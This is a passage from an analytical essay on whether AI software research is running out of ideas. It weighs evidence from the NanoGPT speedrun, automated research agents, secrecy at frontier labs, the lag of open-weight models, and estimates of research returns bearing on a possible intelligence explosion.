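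Agents have done better on a separate track, where contestants may change only the optimizer and related settings and try to reach the target in the fewest steps. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents did about 10,000 training runs in two weeks. The better one needed 2,930 steps, compared with a human record of 2,990. Both relied heavily on methods that people had recently published. When the company required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline.

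*Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports that Prime Intellect later removed internet access and tested 18 models. The best, Claude Fable 5, cut the number of steps from 3,290 to 2,726, closing 82 per cent of the gap to the latest human record of 2,600. None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. The successful agents were better at measuring noise, combining small gains and retesting failed ideas after the recipe had changed.

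Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (June 2026) reported state-of-the-art results from an automated system on three benchmarks, one of which measures how fast a small model can be trained. The system proposes an idea, tests it and uses the result to choose the next experiment. Work of this kind can extend progress for a while even if new ideas remain scarce.

### Gains that may not carry over

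A record shows only that a change helps one very small model. Jordan agrees that some of the tricks are unlikely to scale, especially those that impose extra structure on the network, such as a cap on the model's output scores. Settings tuned to this exact model and target may not scale either.

Jordan tested the October 2024 recipe on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model matched GPT-2's score on the HellaSwag test for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version. That is a 2.5-fold saving, while the small model's training time had by then fallen about 3.5-fold. The two figures use different targets, but they suggest that most of the early gain carried over to a model twelve times larger. The early changes included Muon, which developers have since used in much larger models. There is less reason to expect the later gains to carry over, because contestants found them by tuning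 an already specialized recipe.

An idea can also fail in the speedrun even though it would help elsewhere. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes a couple of dozen changes that three Yale students tried in May 2026. Several of their optimizers keep slow averages that need more than 1,500 steps to become useful, but a whole run at that time lasted only about 1,450. Gradually lengthening the training texts saved computation, but recompiling the program at every change of length took more time than the method saved.

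New components also have to compete with parts that contestants have tuned for months. The students concluded that replacing a part was much harder than adding something small to the existing recipe. Their one success adjusted the output of attention with 36 learned numbers, all starting at zero so that training began exactly as before. This let them cut 30 steps and lowered the record from 81.8 to 81.2 seconds. A mature recipe can therefore look fished out partly because a new component gets less tuning than the one it would replace.

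### Noise, overhead and failed attempts

Small improvements are becoming hard to tell from chance. In the students' tests, the final loss varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.0014. Cutting 30 steps alone raised the loss by 0.0038, so the typical variation was equivalent to about 11 steps, or 0.8 per cent of the run. The average recent record gained only 1.3 per cent. Researchers can detect smaller effects by averaging many runs, but research then takes more compute even if good ideas are no rarer.

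Run time also has a minimum, because some work, such as starting the data loader, doesn't shrink with the number of training steps. That work takes up a larger share of the time as runs get shorter. No one knows how close the minimum is, but slower progress near it would be weak evidence about how efficiently models can learn, so FLOP and training tokens may soon be better measures than seconds.

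The largest gap in the evidence is the work that never led to a record. METR's estimate allows for some failed ideas by successful contestants, but it leaves out people who tried and gave up. METR is somewhat reassured that ten of the 38 contributors by April 2026 produced 90 per cent of the total gain, which suggests that most of the productive effort came from a small group. But that figure covers only people who set records. If the number of unsuccessful contestants has grown, the total effort per improvement has risen while METR's estimate has stayed flat.

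## What frontier laboratories no longer publish

The NanoGPT speedrun is unusually open, but the companies with the most capable models have stopped publishing much of their research. Most of the evidence in earlier sections comes from published ideas, so if the best ideas since about 2022 are secret, transformer design would appear to have stagnated even if it had not.

The bias is worse if companies hide their most valuable ideas first. Suppose a laboratory finds ten improvements a year, eight that each multiply training efficiency by 1.05 and two that each multiply it by 1.5. Together they make training 3.3 times as efficient. If the laboratory published everything until 2022 and only the eight small improvements afterwards, published progress would fall from a factor of 3.3 a year to 1.5. Fishing-out could produce the same decline in published progress, but in this example the laboratory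 is still making as much progress as before.

Secrecy can also slow research down without any fishing-out, because laboratories that can't read each other's work repeat each other's experiments.

### The decline in disclosure

OpenAI described the size, design and training data of GPT-3 in 2020. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it withheld the model's size and architecture, the hardware and training compute, and the methods used to build the dataset and train the model, citing competition and safety. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish and was holding back some papers on generative AI for six months. A fixed delay only postpones publication, but details omitted from a paper may never become public.

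*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average score was about 40, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. Training data and training compute were among the topics companies disclosed least about.

The drop in the average score from 58 to 40 probably overstates the decline in disclosure. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) made several indicators stricter and added companies such as xAI, which scored 14. Among companies scored in both years, Mistral fell by 37 points, Meta by 29 and OpenAI by 14. Amazon, Anthropic and Google fell by only 2 to 6 points, which the stricter indicators could explain. AI21 Labs is a clearer example of reduced disclosure, because it disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

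The index is also only a rough guide to the ideas laboratories withhold, because few of its indicators concern architecture or training methods. Many cover other topics, such as usage policies, data labour and risk.

### Amodei's compute multipliers

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) that every frontier company regularly finds "compute multipliers", which are much like compute-equivalent gains but expressed in training cost. He described multipliers of about 1.2 as frequent, 2 as occasional and 10 as rare. In 2020 his team had estimated algorithmic progress at 1.68-fold a year, and he guessed that the figure was now "maybe ~4x/year".

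Amodei notes that the older figure leaves out hardware and the efficiency of running models on it, so the newer one seems to include both. If operations per dollar grow by 30 per cent a year, the rate that *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* uses, software accounts for a factor of about 3.1 in the fourfold gain. Amodei was also arguing that DeepSeek's low training costs were on trend and not a breakthrough, which is easier to argue if the trend is faster.

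Byrnes objects that the implied total gain in efficiency is far too large. Fourfold progress in each of the seven years that Amodei had worked on transformer language models would multiply efficiency by about 16,000. Byrnes interprets Amodei as claiming a gain of at least 3,000-fold, but estimates that the gain from the learning algorithm since 2018, excluding the transformer itself, is less than 10-fold.

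Byrnes suspects that double-counting explains much of the difference, for instance when engineers restore chip utilization that fell because a cluster had grown. Or suppose a company buys chips that calculate faster with shorter number formats, and its engineers adapt the training process to use them, which cuts costs by a factor of 1.3. Amodei might count this as an algorithmic gain, although the new chips' higher rated speed already includes it. Byrnes is unsure of this interpretation because Amodei knows far more than he does about training language models.

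One reader replied that Amodei was estimating the current rate, not the average since 2018. Byrnes changed his wording but still thinks a total below 3,000 is too charitable an interpretation. The distinction makes a large difference to the total, though. If the rate was 1.68 until 2020 and then rose steadily to 4 by 2025, the total over seven years would be about 330.

Amodei defines a compute multiplier by performance on a task, which better data can raise as much as a better design can, so multipliers may include better data, as another reader had assumed. Byrnes doubts that they do, because Amodei's examples are changes to the architecture and more efficient use of hardware. Patel and Han measured a joint gain of a factor of 1.57 a year from public data and public model recipes. With 30 per cent a year from hardware, the total is a factor of about 2 a year, or half as many doublings as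 in Amodei's figure. The other half could come from secret methods, better utilization or larger gains on the tasks he had in mind, or his guess could be too high.

### The lead over open models

Open-weight models provide a test of how much the closed laboratories could be hiding. If secret methods made training 30 times as efficient, developers without them should be far behind.

In May 2026, Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, using its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. To allow for noise, it recalculated the index many times from resampled benchmark scores and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the samples.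 The average lag was four months, or six if the open model's central estimate had to be higher than the closed model's. A previous analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, had found an average of three months.

With equal physical compute, a lead of $t$ years multiplies effective compute by $g^t$, where $g$ is the yearly gain from software. At the threefold rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, a four-month lead gives a factor of $3^{1/3}$, or about 1.4. Anson Ho's essay for Epoch AI gives a higher best guess of tenfold a year, including post-training, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50.

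| Lag | At 3× a year | At 10× a year | At 50× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.4 | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 3.2 | 7.1 |
| 8 months | 2.1 | 4.6 | 13.6 |

These factors limit the closed laboratories' lead, but the laboratories may have discovered far more since 2022 than that lead suggests. Open developers have matched nearly all of the resulting capability within months, using the same methods or different ones. Developers can't keep an open-weight model's architecture secret, because people need to know it to run the model. If the closed laboratories had made a long series of secret breakthroughs in design, open developers would therefore have had to make up for each one in some other way.

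The four-month figure is probably too low. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones. Closed laboratories also don't always release their best models. If a company keeps a model internal for four months before releasing it, and open models match it four months after release, the company's real lead is eight months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of its analyses, gives lags of six to seven months in cyber capabilities and about seven months on a test of visual and spatial reasoning.

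The method also starts counting late, from the last day on which the leading closed model was no better than the open one rather than from the day a closed model first reached the open model's level. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index, just above the 150.0 of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released more than eight months earlier.

### Distillation, unequal compute and rediscovery

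Distillation is the most serious weakness of this bound. A developer that trains on a closed model's answers can acquire some of its abilities without learning the methods behind them. The lag would then measure how quickly developers can copy a model's behaviour, and the secret methods could be worth much more than a factor of 2.2. Outsiders don't know how much open developers depend on distillation. Amodei took no position on reports that DeepSeek had used it on Western models, and Ho cites Nathan Lambert's argument that it doesn't fully explain how Chinese models catch up.

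Unequal compute often makes the bound tighter. An open developer that matches an older closed model with less compute must have better software than that model had, unless it borrowed the abilities through distillation. Allowing for compute, the closed laboratories' advantage in software is

$$g^{t} \times \frac{C_{\mathrm{open}}}{C_{\mathrm{closed}}}$$

where $C_{\mathrm{open}}$ is the open model's training compute and $C_{\mathrm{closed}}$ that of the older closed model it matches. For example, Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 in January 2026, nearly level with GPT-5 from about six months before. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵, about 11 times as much. At tenfold progress a year, the formula gives an advantage of about 0.26, which would mean that Moonshot's software was nearly four times as efficient as the best closed software.

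That is hard to believe. Distillation and tuning to public benchmarks are more likely explanations. The figure for GPT-5 could also be wrong, since Epoch AI labels it speculative.

The bound would be too low if closed developers used secret methods to train cheaper models instead of better ones. A tenfold efficiency gain could then raise profit margins without changing benchmark scores. Epoch AI's data can't rule this out because they include no training compute for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Amodei claims that companies put their efficiency gains entirely into more capable models, in which case the gains would appear in the scores.

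Open developers may also rediscover secret methods independently. The lag could therefore be short even if there are many secret discoveries, as long as each stays secret only briefly. This is mostly reassuring for the question of fishing-out, because DeepSeek, Moonshot and others still publish their designs, so a rediscovered idea can enter the public record within months.

OpenAI released o1-preview, a reasoning model, in September 2024 without publishing its training recipe. DeepSeek released R1 and described its method the following January. Amodei considers R1 essentially a replication of o1, at a similar scale and with similar results. He attributes the quick catch-up to the method being new, when spending even a little on reinforcement learning produced a large improvement. He expected the opportunity to catch up this quickly to disappear as companies spent more.

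Closed laboratories can also learn from published work. Amodei, who heads a closed laboratory, called DeepSeek's work on V3 innovative, especially its management of the KV cache and its use of mixture-of-experts. He expected American laboratories to adopt these methods if they hadn't already discovered them. He would have less reason to praise published designs if his competitors' secret ones were far ahead.

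### Fast catch-up and better data

The speed at which rivals catch up may suggest that the gains come more from data than from secret designs. A developer can buy data from the same suppliers as its rivals or generate it with their models, but it can't inspect a closed model's architecture, so a lead based mainly on secret designs might last longer. Ho adds that capabilities improved in the year before his essay without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data explains this more easily than design changes that become more valuable with scale.

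If large secret gains exist, they are more likely to be in data and post-training than in architecture, because downloading a model's weights doesn't reveal how its developer made the training data. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open developers, averaged only about 30 on Wan and colleagues' index. The case for data is only suggestive, however, because R1 shows that a training method can spread as quickly as an architecture, and researchers who change employers can take design ideas with them.

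Even companies that publish their designs reveal little about their research effort. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at about $6 million, but Amodei cites reports that the company had 50,000 chips, which he values at about $1 billion. Developers use the additional chips for experiments and for models that aren't ready or need more than one attempt. Two of the transparency indicators cover the total compute behind a model, including experiments, and how that compute is divided between teams. Those figures would help show whether each improvement now takes more work, but compute is among the subjects companies disclose least about.

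## What the cases imply for the returns to research

The returns to research depend on how much researchers improved language models and how much effort that took. Estimates of the improvement vary widely, and for most lines of work nobody has counted the effort. The table compares ten lines of work. It gives each gain as the factor by which the necessary training compute fell, except for attention and the speedrun.

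| Line of work | Gain | Period | Does it grow with scale? | Can it recur? | Known effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer over LSTM | Several hundred-fold at 2023 scale, by a long extrapolation | 2017 | Yes, quickly | Only with a new architecture | Unknown |
| SwiGLU, rotary embeddings, pre-norm and RMSNorm | 1.3 to 2.7 together | 2018–2021 | Unclear | Once each | One author for SwiGLU |
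| Other published modifications | Mostly too small to detect | 2017–2026 | Unclear | Yes, but rarely | Unknown |
| Chinchilla correction | 2.3 to 3.7 at 2023 scale | 2022 | Yes, against the Kaplan rule | Once for each training objective | Over 400 trained models |
| Better pretraining data | 12 at 10¹⁹ FLOP | 2019–2025 | May shrink | Yes, while good text lasts | 59 authors for one dataset |
| Reasoning training | About 10, partly from longer answers | 2024–2025 | Unknown | Probably | Unknown |
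| Mixture-of-experts | 2 to 7 or more | 2017–2025 | Yes, slowly | Partly | Hundreds of trained models |
| Attention | 437-fold smaller cache at DeepSeek | 2019–2026 | With text length | Yes, but saving less memory | Unknown |
| Muon over AdamW | 1.1 to 2 | 2024 | Disputed | Yes | Unknown |
| NanoGPT speedrun | 31-fold shorter training time | 2024–2026 | Early gains mostly carried over | Yes, in small steps | About 1,650 hours |

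At a fixed scale, a single design change has rarely cut training compute by more than half. Mixture-of-experts is the main exception. Most of the larger figures do not measure the effect of a single design change at a fixed scale. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction became more valuable as developers used more compute. Better data and reasoning training are not design changes, and the speedrun figure combines the gains from 77 records.

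The gains don't shrink steadily over time, as they would if researchers had taken the best ideas first. Fine-grained experts and reasoning training came years after SwiGLU and gave larger gains. Some gains also went unnoticed because few people questioned defaults such as the Kaplan rule, expert size or the AdamW learning rate, so the late discovery of these gains doesn't show that they were hard to find.

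Only the speedrun has an estimate of total effort, and METR considers that estimate highly uncertain. The speedrun is also a poor guide to the cost of research at large companies. One contributor said that a lack of ideas, not of compute, had limited his progress, whereas large developers use much of their compute for experiments.

### Growth in research effort

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects the best public figures on research effort. Total staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and a separate estimate for OpenAI and Anthropic gives the same range for 2022 to 2024. The world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. In 2024, OpenAI used about a tenth of its research compute on final training runs, which left most of it for experiments.

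Cunningham and colleagues combine staff and compute into one measure of total effort by weighting the growth rate of each by its share of spending. They use spending shares because a company trying to get the most from its budget will spend more on the inputs that contribute more. If a third of spending goes to staff and two-thirds to compute, total effort grows 2.8-fold a year when staff doubles and 3.2-fold when it triples. Cunningham and colleagues settle on a threefold increase.

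The exact weights on staff and chips matter little, because the two grow at similar rates. But these figures may not describe research well, since headcounts include people who do no research, and the world's computing capacity includes chips used to serve customers.

AI agents that write research code are also part of research effort. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave agents out because no company has published how much it spends on them. If agents accounted for 5 per cent of spending while growing at that pace, total effort would grow about 4.5-fold a year instead of threefold. Estimates of r that ignore agents will increasingly be too high.

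### From growth rates to r

Researchers usually estimate r, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. Erdil and colleagues call this the naive method and consider it suitable for rough estimates. The table shows the resulting values of r for four rates of progress.

| Efficiency gain per year | What it covers | r if effort grows 20% a year | r if effort doubles | r if effort triples |
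|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.24× | Public model recipes | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 1.57× | Public recipes and data | 2.5 | 0.65 | 0.4 |
| 3× | All pretraining progress | 6.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 10× | Pretraining and post-training | 12.6 | 3.3 | 2.1 |

Each figure is a ratio of logarithms, so a threefold gain and a doubling of effort give log 3 / log 2, or about 1.6.

Published estimates of r for AI software fall on both sides of 1, according to Epoch AI. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought point out that these estimates rely on a conservative figure for progress, the threefold annual gain that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues use the same rate with a tripling of effort, which gives an r of 1. But the central estimates of progress that Epoch AI lists, mostly for pretraining, range from threefold to twentyfold a year. If effort triples, these give an r between 1.0 and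 2.7.

Erdil and colleagues compared the naive method with a more careful one on data for the US economy. From 1948 to 2014, productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year and research effort by 5.15 per cent, so the naive method gives an r of 0.27. The more careful method, a statistical model that allows for random shocks, gives 0.25.

This agreement offers limited reassurance, because the same data barely show that research effort affected productivity at all. Effort and productivity rose together so steadily that 67 years of data provided only about as much information as three independent observations for separating λ, the effect of effort on progress, from β. The model's estimates were consistent with λ being zero.

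For language models too, we can calculate the ratio of growth rates from two smooth exponential trends, but we cannot tell from them whether one caused the other. We also cannot tell whether progress per researcher falls because good ideas run out or because researchers duplicate each other's work (crowding). Erdil and colleagues cite surveys of earlier studies across many fields, which found fairly strong losses from crowding and only weakly diminishing returns as the stock of ideas grows.

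The naive method also uses yearly effort, while r depends on cumulative effort. Suppose a field starts with 10 units of past work, and its researchers then do 1, 3 and 9 units in successive years. From the first year to the third, yearly effort grows ninefold, but cumulative effort grows only from 11 to 23 units. If efficiency also grows ninefold, the naive method gives an r of 1, whereas using cumulative effort gives about 3. Companies that expanded rapidly after 2022 built on decades of published research, so this error could be large.

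### Dividing part of the progress by all of the effort

The lowest values of r in the table come from Patel and Han's experiment, which they describe in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. Dividing their 1.24-fold yearly gain from model recipes by a doubling of effort gives 0.3. This is at best an estimate for model design, so it does not show that AI software research as a whole has very low returns.

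If the gains from design, data and everything else are independent, they multiply to give total efficiency, so their growth rates add up. Their values of r also add up if effort on each part grows equally fast. Data improvements alone raised efficiency 1.51-fold a year, which gives an r of about 0.6 if effort doubled every year. Adding the 0.3 for design would give 0.9, but the measured total is only 0.65 because the gains overlap.

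Ten independent lines of research with an r of 0.2 each would together have an r of 2. Each line would look fished out on its own, but overall software efficiency would quadruple every time cumulative effort doubled.

Even for design alone, 0.3 is too low if effort on design grew more slowly than effort on everything else. Millidge thinks developers concentrated on data and scale between 2022 and 2024. If total effort doubled every year but effort on design grew by only 20 per cent, r for design would be about 1.2.

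The joint figure of 1.57 is also incomplete. Patel and Han warn that their small models would not show gains that appear only at larger scale or with longer texts. They left out tokenizers, synthetic data, expert-written data and all post-training. Their measure also excludes methods that save compute only when a model runs, such as grouped-query attention. They tested public recipes and datasets, while the figures for staff growth come from companies that keep many of their methods secret, so dividing one figure by the other compares the results of public work with the effort at those companies.

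### Progress that came from more compute

In his essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho argues that existing estimates of r need two corrections, one upward and one downward. The upward correction comes from faster measured software progress. Ho's best guess is now 10-fold a year instead of 3-fold, and he expects this to raise r "several-fold". By the naive method, it only roughly doubles r, because the growth rate is the logarithm of the yearly gain. Ho also isn't sure how fast software improved before post-training became important, so the higher rate may apply only to recent years.

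The correction that lowers r is to attribute part of the progress to growth in training compute rather than to research. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so progress of 10-fold a year would imply nearly a million-fold gain in efficiency. Ho finds this hard to believe of two models with such similar designs. He suspects that much of the gain came from better data and from scaling up a few methods that work better with more compute. In existing models of an intelligence explosion, all software progress comes from research effort, which sometimes includes compute for experiments. If growth in training compute produced part of the progress, these models overstate the returns to research.

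The size of this correction depends on how much of the progress came from scaling. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew by about 63 per cent a year because developers used more compute. If the threefold estimate includes that growth, the remaining progress is 1.84-fold a year. If research effort doubles each year, r then falls from 1.6 to 0.9. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) gives a similar example. If algorithms improved only half as fast with training compute held constant, r would also halve, which could "very plausibly" prevent a software intelligence explosion.

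Removing the same 63 per cent from progress of 10-fold a year leaves about 6-fold, which gives an r of 2.6 if effort doubles. Scaling would have to explain much more of the progress to bring r below 1. Ho nevertheless considers an explosion less likely than he did before studying the question, because he expects compute to be a strong bottleneck, though he doesn't think this bottleneck would rule one out.

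Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the bottleneck with a deliberately extreme model:

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

Here $C$ is a model's capability, $A$ the quality of the algorithms and $T$ the training compute. If $T$ is 100, raising $A$ from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 has no further effect until developers have more compute. Under these conditions, automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips would eventually stop making progress, however skilled they were.

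But the cases also suggest that researchers may have found methods that favour large scale because compute was growing. With compute fixed, they would have had more reason to look for methods that work well in small training runs. The NanoGPT speedrun is some evidence that such methods exist, since contestants made training 31 times as fast on fixed hardware. Many of the ideas came from elsewhere, however, and the speedrun doesn't show whether a fixed amount of compute could keep producing more capable models.

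### Whether automated data work changes the returns

Progress might speed up once AI systems do the research, even if most past progress came from data. In a comment that Patel and Han paraphrase, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt noted that many past improvements in pretraining data look like ones automated researchers could find by experiment.

Greenblatt was commenting on Patel and Han's results, but his point also limits how far Ho's argument applies. Ho accepts that the training-compute bottleneck may matter less for data, and that better reinforcement learning environments might be enough to cause an explosion.

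Easy automation increases the amount of research effort, but it does not make each doubling of effort more productive. Automated researchers who test every way of filtering the same archive might use up the good filters sooner. To keep returns high, they would also need new sources of data.

Forethought argues that past improvements in data mostly extracted knowledge that people already had, by selecting good pages or paying experts to demonstrate their work. To go beyond the best human work, AI systems would have to create better examples than any that exist. They would also have less to learn from when they invented new techniques, because a new technique would have none of the millions of articles, discussions and programs that taught today's models about the transformer.

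Forethought expects these obstacles to slow an explosion without stopping its acceleration. Suppose successive steps in AI capability would have taken 12, 9 and 7 months. If each takes 50 per cent longer, they take 18, 13.5 and 10.5 months, so each is still shorter than the one before. In the standard model of research, a proportional delay like this lowers the constant k but leaves r unchanged.

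The argument works only if the obstacle is about equally large at every step. If data gets progressively harder to improve as models move beyond human ability, β rises and r falls. Past estimates of r can't rule this out, because they come from a period when developers could still draw on human knowledge. Forethought would be surprised if the obstacles more than doubled the length of an explosion, and notes that data in many areas is already close to the best human quality. If software progress in those areas hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small, but Forethought calls this only plausible and doesn't measure it.

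### When AI systems add to research effort

An r above 1 leads to acceleration if each doubling of efficiency also doubles research effort, as it does when AI systems do all the research. Today AI contributes only part of the effort, so Cunningham and colleagues use a more general condition:

$$r \times \varepsilon \times 6.5 > 1$$

Here ε is the proportional increase in research effort from one extra point on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. The 6.5 means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. If r is 1, progress sustains its own acceleration when each point raises research effort by at least 15 per cent.

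Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each one-point rise in a model's score currently raises research effort by about 9 per cent. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold increase in productivity, which is equivalent to about 9 per cent per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. Even if it is right, doubling efficiency raises research effort only about 1.5-fold, while the next doubling takes twice the work.

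The result depends heavily on r. If software improves 10-fold a year, as Ho estimates, r is 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7 per cent, below the current estimate of 9 per cent. If r is 0.5, the threshold is about 31 per cent. Estimates of past returns are therefore too uncertain to show whether the feedback already sustains itself. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the nine authors call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

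AI may also contribute more to research as models improve. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Progress could therefore start to accelerate even if r stayed the same and new ideas kept getting harder to find.

How hard ideas are to find also depends on who is looking. In the NanoGPT speedrun, METR found that agents made cheap improvements at first and then stalled, while people continued to make progress at about the same cost as before. METR compares the agents to apple pickers who can reach only the lower branches. Once those are picked, running the agents again adds little. A more capable model could reach higher branches, so one generation of AI may run out of ideas while the next can still find more.

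### Which claims the cases support

Falling research productivity has the best support of the three claims people make about fishing-out, at least for leading companies' software as a whole. Suppose progress sped up from threefold a year in 2023 to tenfold a year in 2026, roughly doubling the growth rate, while research effort doubled every year. Effort would then have risen eightfold, so each unit of effort would have produced about a quarter as much growth. Crowding can't easily explain all of this decline. With λ = 3/4, growth per unit of effort would still have fallen by more than half after allowing for duplicated work.

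This calculation probably overstates the acceleration, because the threefold figure covers only pretraining while the tenfold figure includes post-training. A broader measure of effort could still reverse the result. If effort includes all machine-learning research, and that grew by 20 per cent a year, effort rose only 1.7-fold and research productivity went up.

Of the individual lines of work, optimizers that rescale each weight separately and general-purpose data filters look most like cases of falling productivity. Many attempts to improve on AdamW gained little, and newer data filters gained mostly by targeting particular tests. But nobody has recorded how much effort went into either. The controlled trials of transformer modifications found that most ideas fail, but did not show that failure has become more common. The transformer itself is a single case, and the refinements to its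 block are too few to show a trend.

Research on attention and reasoning training shows little sign of falling productivity so far. DeepSeek's successive reductions in the key-value cache haven't become smaller, and changes to reinforcement learning that required fairly few resources have produced large gains. The evidence from mixture-of-experts research is mixed. Activating an ever smaller share of experts brings diminishing gains, but dividing experts into smaller ones, an idea neglected for years, gave a substantial gain.

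In the speedrun, the effort needed for a 1 per cent improvement rose twelvefold. The shift from copying to inventing could explain much of that rise, since METR estimates that original changes took about eight times as much effort per 1 per cent improvement as copied ones.

No case shows that r has fallen. Showing that would require estimates of both progress and effort in at least two periods, and only the speedrun comes close to providing them. In the speedrun, the estimated effort needed for a 1 per cent improvement stayed flat while the training time halved, which is weak evidence against a falling r. The diminishing gains from adding experts aren't evidence of a falling r, because they come from enlarging the model, not from doing more research.

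The evidence that progress is close to a limit is strong only for narrow problems, such as balancing model size against the amount of training text, using a chip's full capacity, or filtering a fixed archive. None of these limits applies to transformer design as a whole.

Some apparent ceilings exist only because another part of the system hasn't improved. Suppose two steps in training each take an hour. Making one of them ten times as fast cuts the total from 120 minutes to 66, and making it instantaneous would save only another six. The gains from speeding up that step then look exhausted, but further work on it becomes worthwhile again once someone speeds up the other step.
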